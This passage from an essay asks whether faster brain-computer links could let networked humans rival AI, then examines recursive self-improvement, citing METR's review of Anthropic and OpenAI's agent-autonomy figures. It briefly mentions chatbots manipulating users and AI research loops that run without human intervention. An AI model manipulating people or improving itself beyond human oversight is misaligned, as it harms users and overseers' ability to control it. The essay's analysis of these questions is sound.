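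A person or program therefore has to work out which patterns in one brain correspond to which in the other. Decoders for speech and typing learn such correspondences from thousands of examples in which the right answer is known. Harrell read sentences from a screen or confirmed that the system had understood him, and Meta's volunteers typed sentences that the researchers had chosen. A thought that nobody has put into words provides no known answer to learn from. If the person having the thought describes it to train the program, the description has the limits of language that the link was supposed to avoid.

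The LessWrong post *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* makes the more hopeful argument that people could learn a shared neural code by using it, as they learn a language, so engineers would not have to define what each signal means. Children learn to understand speech in a similar way, without instructions for turning sounds into meanings.

Some evidence suggests that brains can adapt like this. In the typing trial, the faster participant began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the decoder's design stayed fixed and its accuracy stayed about the same, so most of the improvement came from him. But he was practising a movement with a known target and a visible result. Someone learning to understand another person's raw brain activity would have to work out what the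 signals meant, and the other person couldn't explain them.

Brains may also differ less than the problem suggests, at least in the areas that control movement. *Text Without Typing* reports that the median word error rate was 66.5 per cent when Meta's researchers trained their system on one person's recordings, and 47.8 per cent when they combined the recordings of all nine people. Other people's recordings must have contained something that helped the system read each person's brain. Part of the improvement may come from learning how MEG recordings behave in general, and all nine people were typing in English on the same kind of keyboard. The result doesn't show that memories or half-formed ideas are similar across brains.

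Nick Bostrom raised a more basic doubt in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on how machines might surpass people. If the brain can learn to interpret a new stream of data from an implant, he asks, why not use that ability to interpret the same data displayed to the eyes, without surgery? The eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large area of cortex is ready to interpret them.

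I find no good answer to this objection in the arguments for implants that deliver information to healthy people. The objection is weaker against implants that read from the brain, since people have no output channel as fast as their eyes. Against those implants, Bostrom relies on his more general view that healthy people could get most of the same benefits, at far less risk, by using their ordinary senses and muscles with a computer outside the body.

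He also argued that more data would not make people think faster unless engineers upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it. Those parts are most of the brain, so engineers would in effect have to build a general artificial intelligence, and they would then have no reason to put it inside a skull. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes linked people could outdo strong AI, because the most powerful link would itself require strong AI.

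The linguist Mark Dingemanse objected on different grounds in *The Space Between Our Heads*, a 2020 essay in the magazine Aeon. He sees language as the way people decide which thoughts to share, and then question, correct and commit themselves to what has been said. People who want to bypass language tend to see it as a poor way to carry thoughts. Someone who drafts an angry reply and deletes it has used language well, and most people would not want a faster link that sent the anger directly.

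Words also usually show who is speaking, which a direct link might not do. The philosopher William Hirstein proposed in 2008 that scientists could connect the brain areas that represent one person's experience to the areas that control another person's thinking. He expected the receiver to recognise the experience as someone else's. *Mine or Yours?* tested a similar arrangement with language models. When one model received another's priority in a signed text message, it never reported that priority as its own. When it received the other model's memory directly, as internal data with the same weight as its own memory, it reported the other's priority as its own original assignment in about half its answers. Human brains may be better at telling the difference, but nobody has been able to test this. If they are not, people joined in this way could not reliably say who had thought of what, or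 who had agreed to it.

### Company plans

Neuralink has the most ambitious published targets. In June 2025 it said it aimed to increase the electrodes in each implant from about 1,000 to more than 25,000 by 2028, though this is a target for hardware, not communication speed. In 2024 it reported that its first participant, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second. That is an excellent result for someone with his paralysis, but slightly below the 10 or so that Neuralink's own engineers reached with an ordinary mouse.

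Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced its launch in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding. It wants to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons, and to send and receive signals by ultrasound. If this approach worked, it could reach far more of the brain with less damage. In the announcement, the company described a research programme but gave no figures for communication speed.

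Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for Uploading Inc, outline a path with five levels: commands, language, meaning, whole scenarios and two-way exchange between minds. Harrell's cursor control is at the first level, and his decoded sentences are at the second.

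## What people joined by faster links could do together

Suppose people could put words, pictures and plans into a network as fast as they can think of them. Premise 4 is that people linked this way would gain enormously. How much they would gain depends on the kind of link. It might only let people send each other messages faster. It might raise a group's collective intelligence, meaning the group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the abilities of its members. Or it might join the members so closely that they became a single mind.

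Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. For example, a team can design a bridge that no member could have designed alone, even though no member shares another's thoughts.

Not every group has an intelligence of its own. As a test, Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, suggests asking whether the process fails when its parts are removed, added or swapped. The average of a hundred people's guesses at the weight of an ox barely changes if one person leaves, but a surgical team has to stop operating if its anaesthetist does. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) likewise distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds" from what collaborating groups achieve.

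Vinge (2011) returned to the subject in notes for a talk to librarians, which are also called *The Technological Singularity*. He mostly had faster messages in mind. He listed "Humanity plus Computer Networks" as a path to the singularity, and hoped that people on this path could guide the other paths, including AI, towards safe outcomes. He also observed that the world's keenest hobbyists on almost any topic were now "just down the hall". But people can reach these hobbyists because search engines find them and email is free, so someone who types slowly gets nearly all of that benefit.

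### Global brains

Heylighen's idea of a global brain belongs to a tradition that goes back to the 1990s. Schneider (2024) writes in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that its proponents expected the internet to link users into a single system, something like a self-aware nervous system for the planet. She finds this view rather utopian because its proponents did not foresee social media bubbles, cybersecurity threats or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

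The AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicts that a global brain, rather than any individual AI system, will become superintelligent. He compares the mind of today's society to that of a small child who has grown up without language or books. He also describes a "mindplex", which is much closer to a merged mind. Its members would keep their own goals and knowledge but could put thoughts directly into each other's minds, borrow each other's goals, or fuse temporarily. They could also give each other copies of themselves to consult.

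Software could already do some of this, since a program can run in two places at once. People would first need a way to translate between brains, and nobody knows how to copy a person. Goertzel's global brain also includes early forms of strong AI from the start, so it is a poor model for a humanity that outdoes strong AI by connecting people.

Schneider, a philosopher, defends a more careful version, which she calls the Global Brain Argument:

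- **P1.** AI keeps improving until some systems are "hyperintelligent". These are either superintelligent, outdoing people in every way, or "savants", which far exceed people in some ways but have serious defects.
- **P2.** At least one of these systems becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
- **P3.** People become "d-nodes" in the system, meaning that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
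- **P4.** If all of this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

She thinks P1 is already true, because she counts chatbots that write a long paper in seconds but make up facts as savants. She thinks P3 is also true, because social media users are in a feedback loop with the algorithms that choose what they see. She isn't sure about P2, partly because governments may have systems that outsiders can't inspect, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years.

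Schneider's definitions make P1 and P3 easy to satisfy, so her conclusion is weaker than it seems. Someone scrolling through short videos is a d-node, but being part of an intelligent system doesn't make them more intelligent. Schneider fears that people will instead lose some control over their own lives by relying on chatbots that manipulate them.

She also defines her global brain as an artificial system in which human users are nodes, along with data centres and cameras. Faster links would connect people to it more closely, but she says a phone is enough to make someone a node. Her argument gives no reason to think that removing the limit on input speed would make people collectively more capable.

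### Superintelligence without implants

The economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individuals lack. If that counts as superintelligence, people have already gained a great deal from working together.

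Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a similar history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better brains. Language allowed knowledge to build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

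This is probably the best historical support for premise 4, but the scribe pressing marks into clay must have been slower than someone typing. Writing mattered because records lasted and other people could use them. Printing gave authors many more readers, although they still wrote by hand. In both cases society gained a great deal, although individuals wrote no faster than before.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. To illustrate it, he imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population but deliberately keeps the communication technology the same. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and new ideas would appear very quickly. This gain comes from the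 larger population rather than from faster links. He thought that better networks and organisations might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but that they would more likely just make humanity gradually better at solving problems.

### The receiver's limit

Faster writing is useful only if somebody can read the result. Someone who reads at 40 bits per second can follow at most four people writing at 10 bits per second. If an interface lets each writer produce 100 bits per second, the reader can't keep up with even one.

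The same limit applies to a whole population. If everyone writes at *r* bits per second and reads at *R*, the average piece of text can have at most *R*/*r* readers. With *R* at 40 and *r* at 100, that is 0.4, so at least 60 per cent of what people wrote would go unread. Each person would still take in 40 bits per second.

This assumes that people write and read at the same time. In practice they have to alternate, so someone who finishes writing sooner has more time to read. Suppose everyone spends all their time on one or the other, and each text has *k* readers. If people write for a share *f* of the time, the amount written, multiplied by its readers, must equal the amount read:

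f × r × k = (1 − f) × R

Each person then takes in *rkR*/(*R* + *rk*) bits per second. The table shows the result for a reading speed of 40.

| Readers per text | Taken in, writing at 10 bits/s | Taken in, writing at 100 bits/s | Taken in, writing instantly | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29 | 40 | 5 times |
| 10 | 29 | 38 | 40 | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 1.04 times |

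Two people writing only to each other could therefore exchange up to five times as much, if they always had something ready to say. But when a piece of writing has a wide audience, as a scientific paper or a news report does, the writer's speed makes almost no difference to how much people learn. Most of the material on a network of millions of people would have a wide audience.

To take in more, people would have to read faster, receive information directly into the brain, or choose better what to read. Choosing better looks more promising, because a device that wrote to the brain would have to improve on the eyes, which already deliver far more than a reader can use.

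### Letting software do the reading

An AI system could read everything people write and give each person a summary of what matters to them. A million people writing at 10 bits per second would produce 10 million bits per second. A person reading at 40 bits per second could take in four millionths of that, so the system would have to leave out or condense the rest.

People have always relied on others, such as editors, managers and librarians, to filter information, and a good filter can help more than a fast link. Weyl's example is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Workers given carefully chosen information about the wider production process got better at improving their own part of it. No company can teach every worker everything that goes into a car, Weyl said, "so you have to take a bet" on what is most relevant.

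A simple filter can pick out messages that mention a given subject, but it would miss that a chemist's remark about drying paint could solve a baker's problem with icing. To catch that, the software would have to understand both trades and find a connection that neither person had seen. It would then be doing the most valuable part of the group's thinking. The baker would still benefit, so this reply does save premise 4, but it weakens premise 5, because much of the credit for what the linked people achieved would belong to AI.

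Vinge comes close to admitting this in his notes. He wrote that no human being would ever see most stored data, and that any miracles in it were "the domain of the machines". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists how to manage differences in intelligence and bandwidth between people and AI systems in mixed groups as an important open question.

### Measuring the intelligence of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 40 groups of three people up to five hours of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. A single factor, which they called *c*, accounted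 for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, compared with 18 per cent for the next factor.

Each group then played checkers against a computer. Its *c* score predicted how well it played, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). The correlation between the members' average intelligence and how well the group played was only 0.18, which could have been chance. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results.

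Groups had higher *c* scores when members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion did not predict *c*. One of the tasks was typing as a group, and groups that did it well also tended to play checkers well. That could reflect how they divided the work as much as how fast anyone typed.

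Woolley and colleagues asked whether better electronic tools could make groups more intelligent, and *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* gives a partial answer. A single factor, *c*, explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that could communicate only by text. So the pattern holds even when people have to type everything. But *c* describes how consistently groups differ from one another, not how well they perform overall, so it can't show that the typing groups did as well as the others or that a group does better than its best member.

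Researchers dispute whether *c* exists. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of 1,359 groups. Researchers connected with Woolley had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across the samples that tested it, the average correlation between *c* and performance on a later task was 0.26, half the figure from the checkers games. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

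Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*. The way a group worked together predicted *c* best, ahead of the members' skills. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the analysis covered only the team's own studies and left out most of the unfavourable ones. Two factors fitted the results of their experiment with 29 groups of students better than one. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which the members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

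Other critics accept some kind of group factor but explain it differently. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012) discusses Woodley and Bell's suggestion that *c* might largely reflect the members' personalities. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* emphasizes ability and confidence in pairs, and warns that most people score so highly on the eyes test that it may not distinguish between them.

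Both sides measured groups of six people or fewer, so their results are weak evidence about a network of millions. If Riedl and colleagues are right, how people work together matters a great deal, and improving it could help. But a faster link wouldn't necessarily make people take turns more evenly, and could just as easily help the most talkative member dominate.

### Why bigger groups get harder to run

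In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, stated what became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Someone has to divide the work again, and new members have to talk to the others and learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 20 make 190.

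Faster links would let a closely coordinated team grow usefully larger, but nowhere near the size of humanity. If every pair in a team needs ten minutes of discussion a day, each member of a 49-person team spends eight hours talking to the other 48 and has no time for other work. With the largest gain in the table, each discussion would take a fifth as long, and the team could grow to 241 members before reaching the same limit.

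Large organisations avoid the problem by dividing the work, appointing managers and agreeing on standards, so that most members never need to talk to each other. But some work can't be divided. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, comes close to testing what happens when nobody has to type, because the agents can write much faster than people. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that the agents together did no better on complex reasoning than individual leading models. They rarely combined information that different agents held, and they often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts received no reply, and many replies were generic or missed the point.

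People might do better, since they have friendships, shared projects and reasons to care about the answer. The agents' failure also doesn't show that a better-organised network of agents would fail. But fast output and many members were not enough in this case.

### Did cheaper communication produce more science?

Scientists make a good test case because they depend on each other's ideas and leave a record of who worked with whom. American universities joined Bitnet, an early computer network, at different times during the 1980s. In "Restructuring Research" (2008), the economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb used these different dates to study Bitnet's effect on papers in seven engineering journals, and found that it increased collaboration between universities. Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones, and the effect was largest for universities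 in the same area.

Bitnet therefore brought more people into joint research, which is the kind of gain we would expect if premise 4 is true. But it gave them a new connection when they had only post, telephone and travel, so its effect doesn't show what speeding up an existing connection would do. More joint papers also don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

Studies of other fields give the internet a smaller role. *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016) examined a jump in co-authorship in physics education research. Email had made remote collaboration easier during the same period, but high-energy physicists also adopted email early and had no similar jump, so the paper concludes that email was probably not the main cause. *Network Structure, Self-Organization and the Growth of International Collaboration in Science* (2009) cites research showing that nearly all collaborations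 begin in person. Scientists then use the internet to exchange data and drafts.

A French study, *Spatial Structure of the Internet Traffic*, found that regions with more internet traffic per scientist also published more papers per scientist, roughly in proportion. It concludes that using the internet makes researchers more productive, but productive researchers may simply use the internet more. The traffic it measured included incoming data, so even if the conclusion is right, the benefit may come from what scientists read rather than what they send.

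The same difficulty affects research on collaborators. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that foreign-trained academics in the United States averaged 89 collaborators over the previous three years, compared with 65 for those trained in the country. In both groups, people with wider networks were more likely to publish papers in the top 1 per cent. According to the study, productive scientists may build up both larger networks and more high-impact papers, and unobserved funding or team roles may influence both.

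### More minds, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best general argument for large gains in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990", published in 1993. An idea costs no more to invent when more people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result, technology should improve faster in a larger population. In his simplest model, technology *A* grows at a rate proportional to population *p*:

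growth rate of A = g × p

Here *g* measures how inventive each person is. For most of history, better technology meant more people and not richer ones, because extra food let the population grow until incomes fell back to subsistence. Population therefore rose with technology, as *A* to the power 1/(1 − α), where α is the percentage by which output rises when the number of workers rises by one per cent and the land stays the same. Putting the two together gives

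growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Larger populations should therefore grow faster in percentage terms. Kremer found that world population roughly followed this pattern until the twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together had the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. These places also differed in crops, animals and climate, so population may not be the whole explanation.

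The receiver's limit only partly applies to Kremer's argument. A farmer can use a better plough without reading the inventor's notes, so a society can benefit from many more ideas than any member could follow. But inventors usually have to understand earlier work before they can improve on it.

The gain in Kremer's model comes from increasing the number of people who share ideas. Joining two isolated populations of equal size doubles that number for both, but giving faster implants to people who are already online doesn't change it. Connecting people who are still offline, or translating research into more languages, would produce that gain more directly.

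Faster input could still raise *g* by freeing inventors' time. If researchers spent a fifth of their working hours typing and typing became instant, they would have a quarter more time for everything else. That would be a valuable gain, but much smaller than having a million times as many researchers, as Bostrom's imaginary planet does.

### Conformity, conflicting aims and privacy

Closer links can also make a group less intelligent. The average of many guesses is often accurate because people make different mistakes, which cancel out. If everyone hears the first guess before making their own, they may all make the same mistake. Matthews notes that people readily copy the emotions and norms of those around them, mostly within groups they already belong to.

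This can happen among scientists too. *Differences in collaboration structures and impact among prominent researchers* (2022) cites research showing that centralised fields, where the same people repeatedly write papers together, are more likely to pass on claims that other researchers can't reproduce. A network that linked every scientist to every other could make all of science more like these fields, unless some groups worked apart for long enough to disagree.

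Nor do people who communicate easily necessarily want the same things. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024) proposes a measure of group intelligence that takes this into account. It multiplies three scores for each member and averages the results. One score describes the individual, another how strongly they identify with the group, and the last how well their goals match the group's, which can be negative. In one example, two members score

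((0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3)) / 2 ≈ 0.15

In another example, three more people join, two of whom have goals that conflict with the group's, and the result falls to about 0.09. These numbers are invented, and the measure assumes that conflict reduces intelligence without testing it. Still, faster messages seem unlikely to turn a negative score for shared goals into a positive one, since two companies bidding for the same contract already understand each other's aims and still compete.

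Better-designed communication can help when people disagree less than they appear to. Weyl points to Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people how posts cluster by ideology and where seemingly different ideas overlap. He also values common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing changes until a child laughs. The laugh carries very little information, but it creates common knowledge because the whole crowd hears it.

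The loss of privacy could be worse than on social media, because a link that reads the brain might pick up things its user never meant to say. Matthews expects hacking and coercion to be as serious for such links as for computers now, and sees few reasons to think directly linked minds would bring progress. Schneider adds that people might not know which systems they belonged to, since one app can feed several networks with different owners. She warns that a government could use a global brain for surveillance, and that merely knowing about it would make people obey.

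A complete merger would remove conflicts between members, but only by removing their independence. Schneider compares this to the cells of an animal, which lose much of the freedom that single-celled organisms have. Rao, in *Graph Minds*, observes that people seem to fear such a merger more than conquest by machines. He thinks the fear may be exaggerated and is looking for a safe form of collective mind, but he accepts that one may not exist.

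A merged mind also might not think more than its members would separately. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, a far wider link than any company has proposed between people, and the person still thinks about one thing at a time. If a merged mind worked the same way, ten people who joined it would go from ten trains of thought to one.

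## How a fast AI-driven singularity would work

Once AI developers have trained a model, they can run thousands of copies of it as separate trains of thought instead of merging them into one. Each copy can work on a different problem, and one of those problems can be how to build a better model.

AI agents write research code, run experiments and sometimes suggest ideas. The ideas that work make training more efficient, so developers can train a more capable model on the same computers. The new model is better at research, and developers use it to help develop the next one.

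Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they disagree about what counts. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found people using the term to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, fully autonomous growth, or growth faster than exponential. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as a process that needs no human intervention.

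A gain also has to carry over to the next round. A model that spends longer on a question may answer it better, but it may be exactly the same model when the next question arrives, as *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), points out.

### When the loop speeds up

Good's chain of ever better machines would slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the simplest case, in which AI does all AI research, the stock of computers is fixed, and the amount of research labour is proportional to the quality of the software.

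Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the research labour. Suppose each doubling takes *d* times as much labour as the one before:

time for the next doubling = (*d* / 2) × time for the last doubling

Progress speeds up if *d* is less than 2, stays steady if it equals 2, and slows down if it is greater. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | *d* = 1.5 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 |
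|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 12 | 60.8 |
| All five | 37 | 60 | 158 |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Real software can't improve without limit, so *d* would have to rise at some point. But even five doublings would make the software 32 times as good. They would take three years in the first column and thirteen in another.

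The best available figures put *d* close to the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of both training efficiency and research effort at roughly threefold a year. At equal growth rates, *d* is 2. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would lower *d* to about 1.4. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become so much harder to find that steady progress has required more and more researchers.

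### Copies, speed and direct exchange

Human researchers take decades to train, and their expertise dies with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) contrasts AI with humans, who each have to start from scratch because nobody can copy and paste the knowledge. Once a laboratory has trained an AI to do good research, it can run as many copies as its computers allow.

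The copies can work in parallel and don't need sleep. In October 2026, the average researcher at OpenAI ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to a company report described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI.

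Parallel work can't replace speed when each step depends on the one before. Ten researchers can test ten ideas at once, but they can't start on the eleventh if it depends on the results. An AI system that reasons quickly gets through the whole sequence sooner. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, and guessed that AI would progress perhaps 50 times faster. He thought that making computers 1,000 times faster, with the researchers unchanged, would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most.

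AI systems can also exchange results without a person in between. An agent that finishes an experiment can send its code, data and notes to every other agent, and each can read a 10,000-word report within seconds. A person reading at 40 bits per second would need about 20 minutes. If a person has to read each report before the next experiment starts, the laboratory loses most of this advantage.

Having many agents that exchange messages quickly doesn't guarantee good research, as MoltBook showed. But a laboratory has an easier problem than a social network, because it can give its agents a shared goal and discard ways of organizing them that work badly.

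### Limited computers and slow experiments

Faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. If waiting for experiments takes up a quarter of a project, researchers who thought infinitely fast would finish it only four times as fast. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup implies that only about 2 per cent of the work can't go faster.

Laboratories could run more experiments at once, but they would need more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A hundred thousand AI researchers sharing those machines might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

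They could respond by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. But small experiments may miss a lot. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, pre-training efficiency has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some of the best improvements may therefore help little until someone builds a bigger computer. The pattern could also arise because laboratories have been buying bigger computers and looking for methods that suit them. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

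Improving one part of the process can also stop helping once another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one step to almost nothing, training needs about half as much in total, but that total won't fall much further until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

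*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves the rest to people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test on code whose easy improvements people had already found. Volunteers had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement then took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from a late version of the code, with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions.

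More money can relieve a shortage of computers. Better AI earns revenue, which pays for chips, which produce better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that this economic loop and the research loop can together produce explosive growth. The economic loop is slower because factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled for that reason in the first three months of 2026.

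### Chollet's case for civilisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". His argument is the closest of these to the case for a networked humanity, because he holds that civilisation is what improves itself.

In Chollet's view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve little, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. Most of what people know how to do is stored outside their heads, in books, computers and institutions. No individual could build an AI more intelligent than a person, though civilisation may do so through the work of countless people over a long time.

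Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI system would be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than any single person to build something better than itself. The loop of self-improvement has already been running for thousands of years, and he thought it had produced roughly linear progress because whenever one part improves, the others hold it back.

In his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that players of the board game Go had built up a large body of knowledge over generations. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started without any of it, overtook them all in three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky argued that if a machine can surpass a whole civilisation's knowledge of Go, someone needs to explain why it could not do the same in AI research.

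A Go program can improve quickly partly because it gets the result as soon as a game ends, and each game takes so little computing that it can play millions. Some AI research tasks, such as making code run faster, are similar, but judging whether a new idea is worth a month of computing is not. Still, Go shows that a long history of human effort on a task is no evidence that a machine would need a long time too.

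Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether progress is linear. The world economy has grown exponentially, despite everything that might have held it back. He agreed that recent scientific progress looks more linear, but blamed the way people organise science.

Yudkowsky's most interesting example for the comparison with a networked humanity is the chess game Kasparov versus the World. Garry Kasparov, then the best player alive, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to show how badly human brains combine, presumably because of "the inefficiency and low bandwidth of human speech". That gives premise 4 some support, since better links might have made the World a stronger opponent. But copies of an AI system don't have to communicate at the speed of speech, so if his explanation is right, they would already have the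 faster communication that the players lacked.

Chollet was right that the system improving itself today is larger than any one model, since it includes a company's staff, its investors and the factories that make its chips. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because the many AI workers in a laboratory could form a fast-moving society of their own. The wider economy would limit that society only where the society needed something the economy supplies slowly, such as computers.

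### Who does the research now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code from 2021 to 2023. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 agents were writing entire files.

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). However, the share of code that AI writes is much higher than the share of work it does independently. AI writes over 75 per cent of Google's production code, according to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), but only 11.9 per cent of pull requests involve little human interaction.

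OpenAI's report of 18 November comes closer to measuring how independently its agents work. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Working on their own, the agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models.

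People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

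Some of OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. A test at Anthropic gives some reason for that doubt. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

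For now, people still make the decisions in AI development. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) lists selecting research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure as human work, and AISI gave a similar account at the end of November. If those decisions take a tenth of the time needed to produce a new model, automating everything else could make the process at most ten times faster. To speed it up further, a laboratory would have to let AI make the decisions or let people make them less carefully.

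### Whether the pace has changed

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company reported that its models had not reached this threshold. It then invited METR to check, and METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR published an estimate in November that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included test scores for every model the company had built, including three it had not released. The scores began to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but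 METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone has made research about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. The uncertainty extends well above and below the threshold, so it is unclear whether the August statement still holds.

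Outsiders can't check much of this. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the review and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The review appeared about two weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. The estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to measure, which are probably the ones AI research improves fastest.

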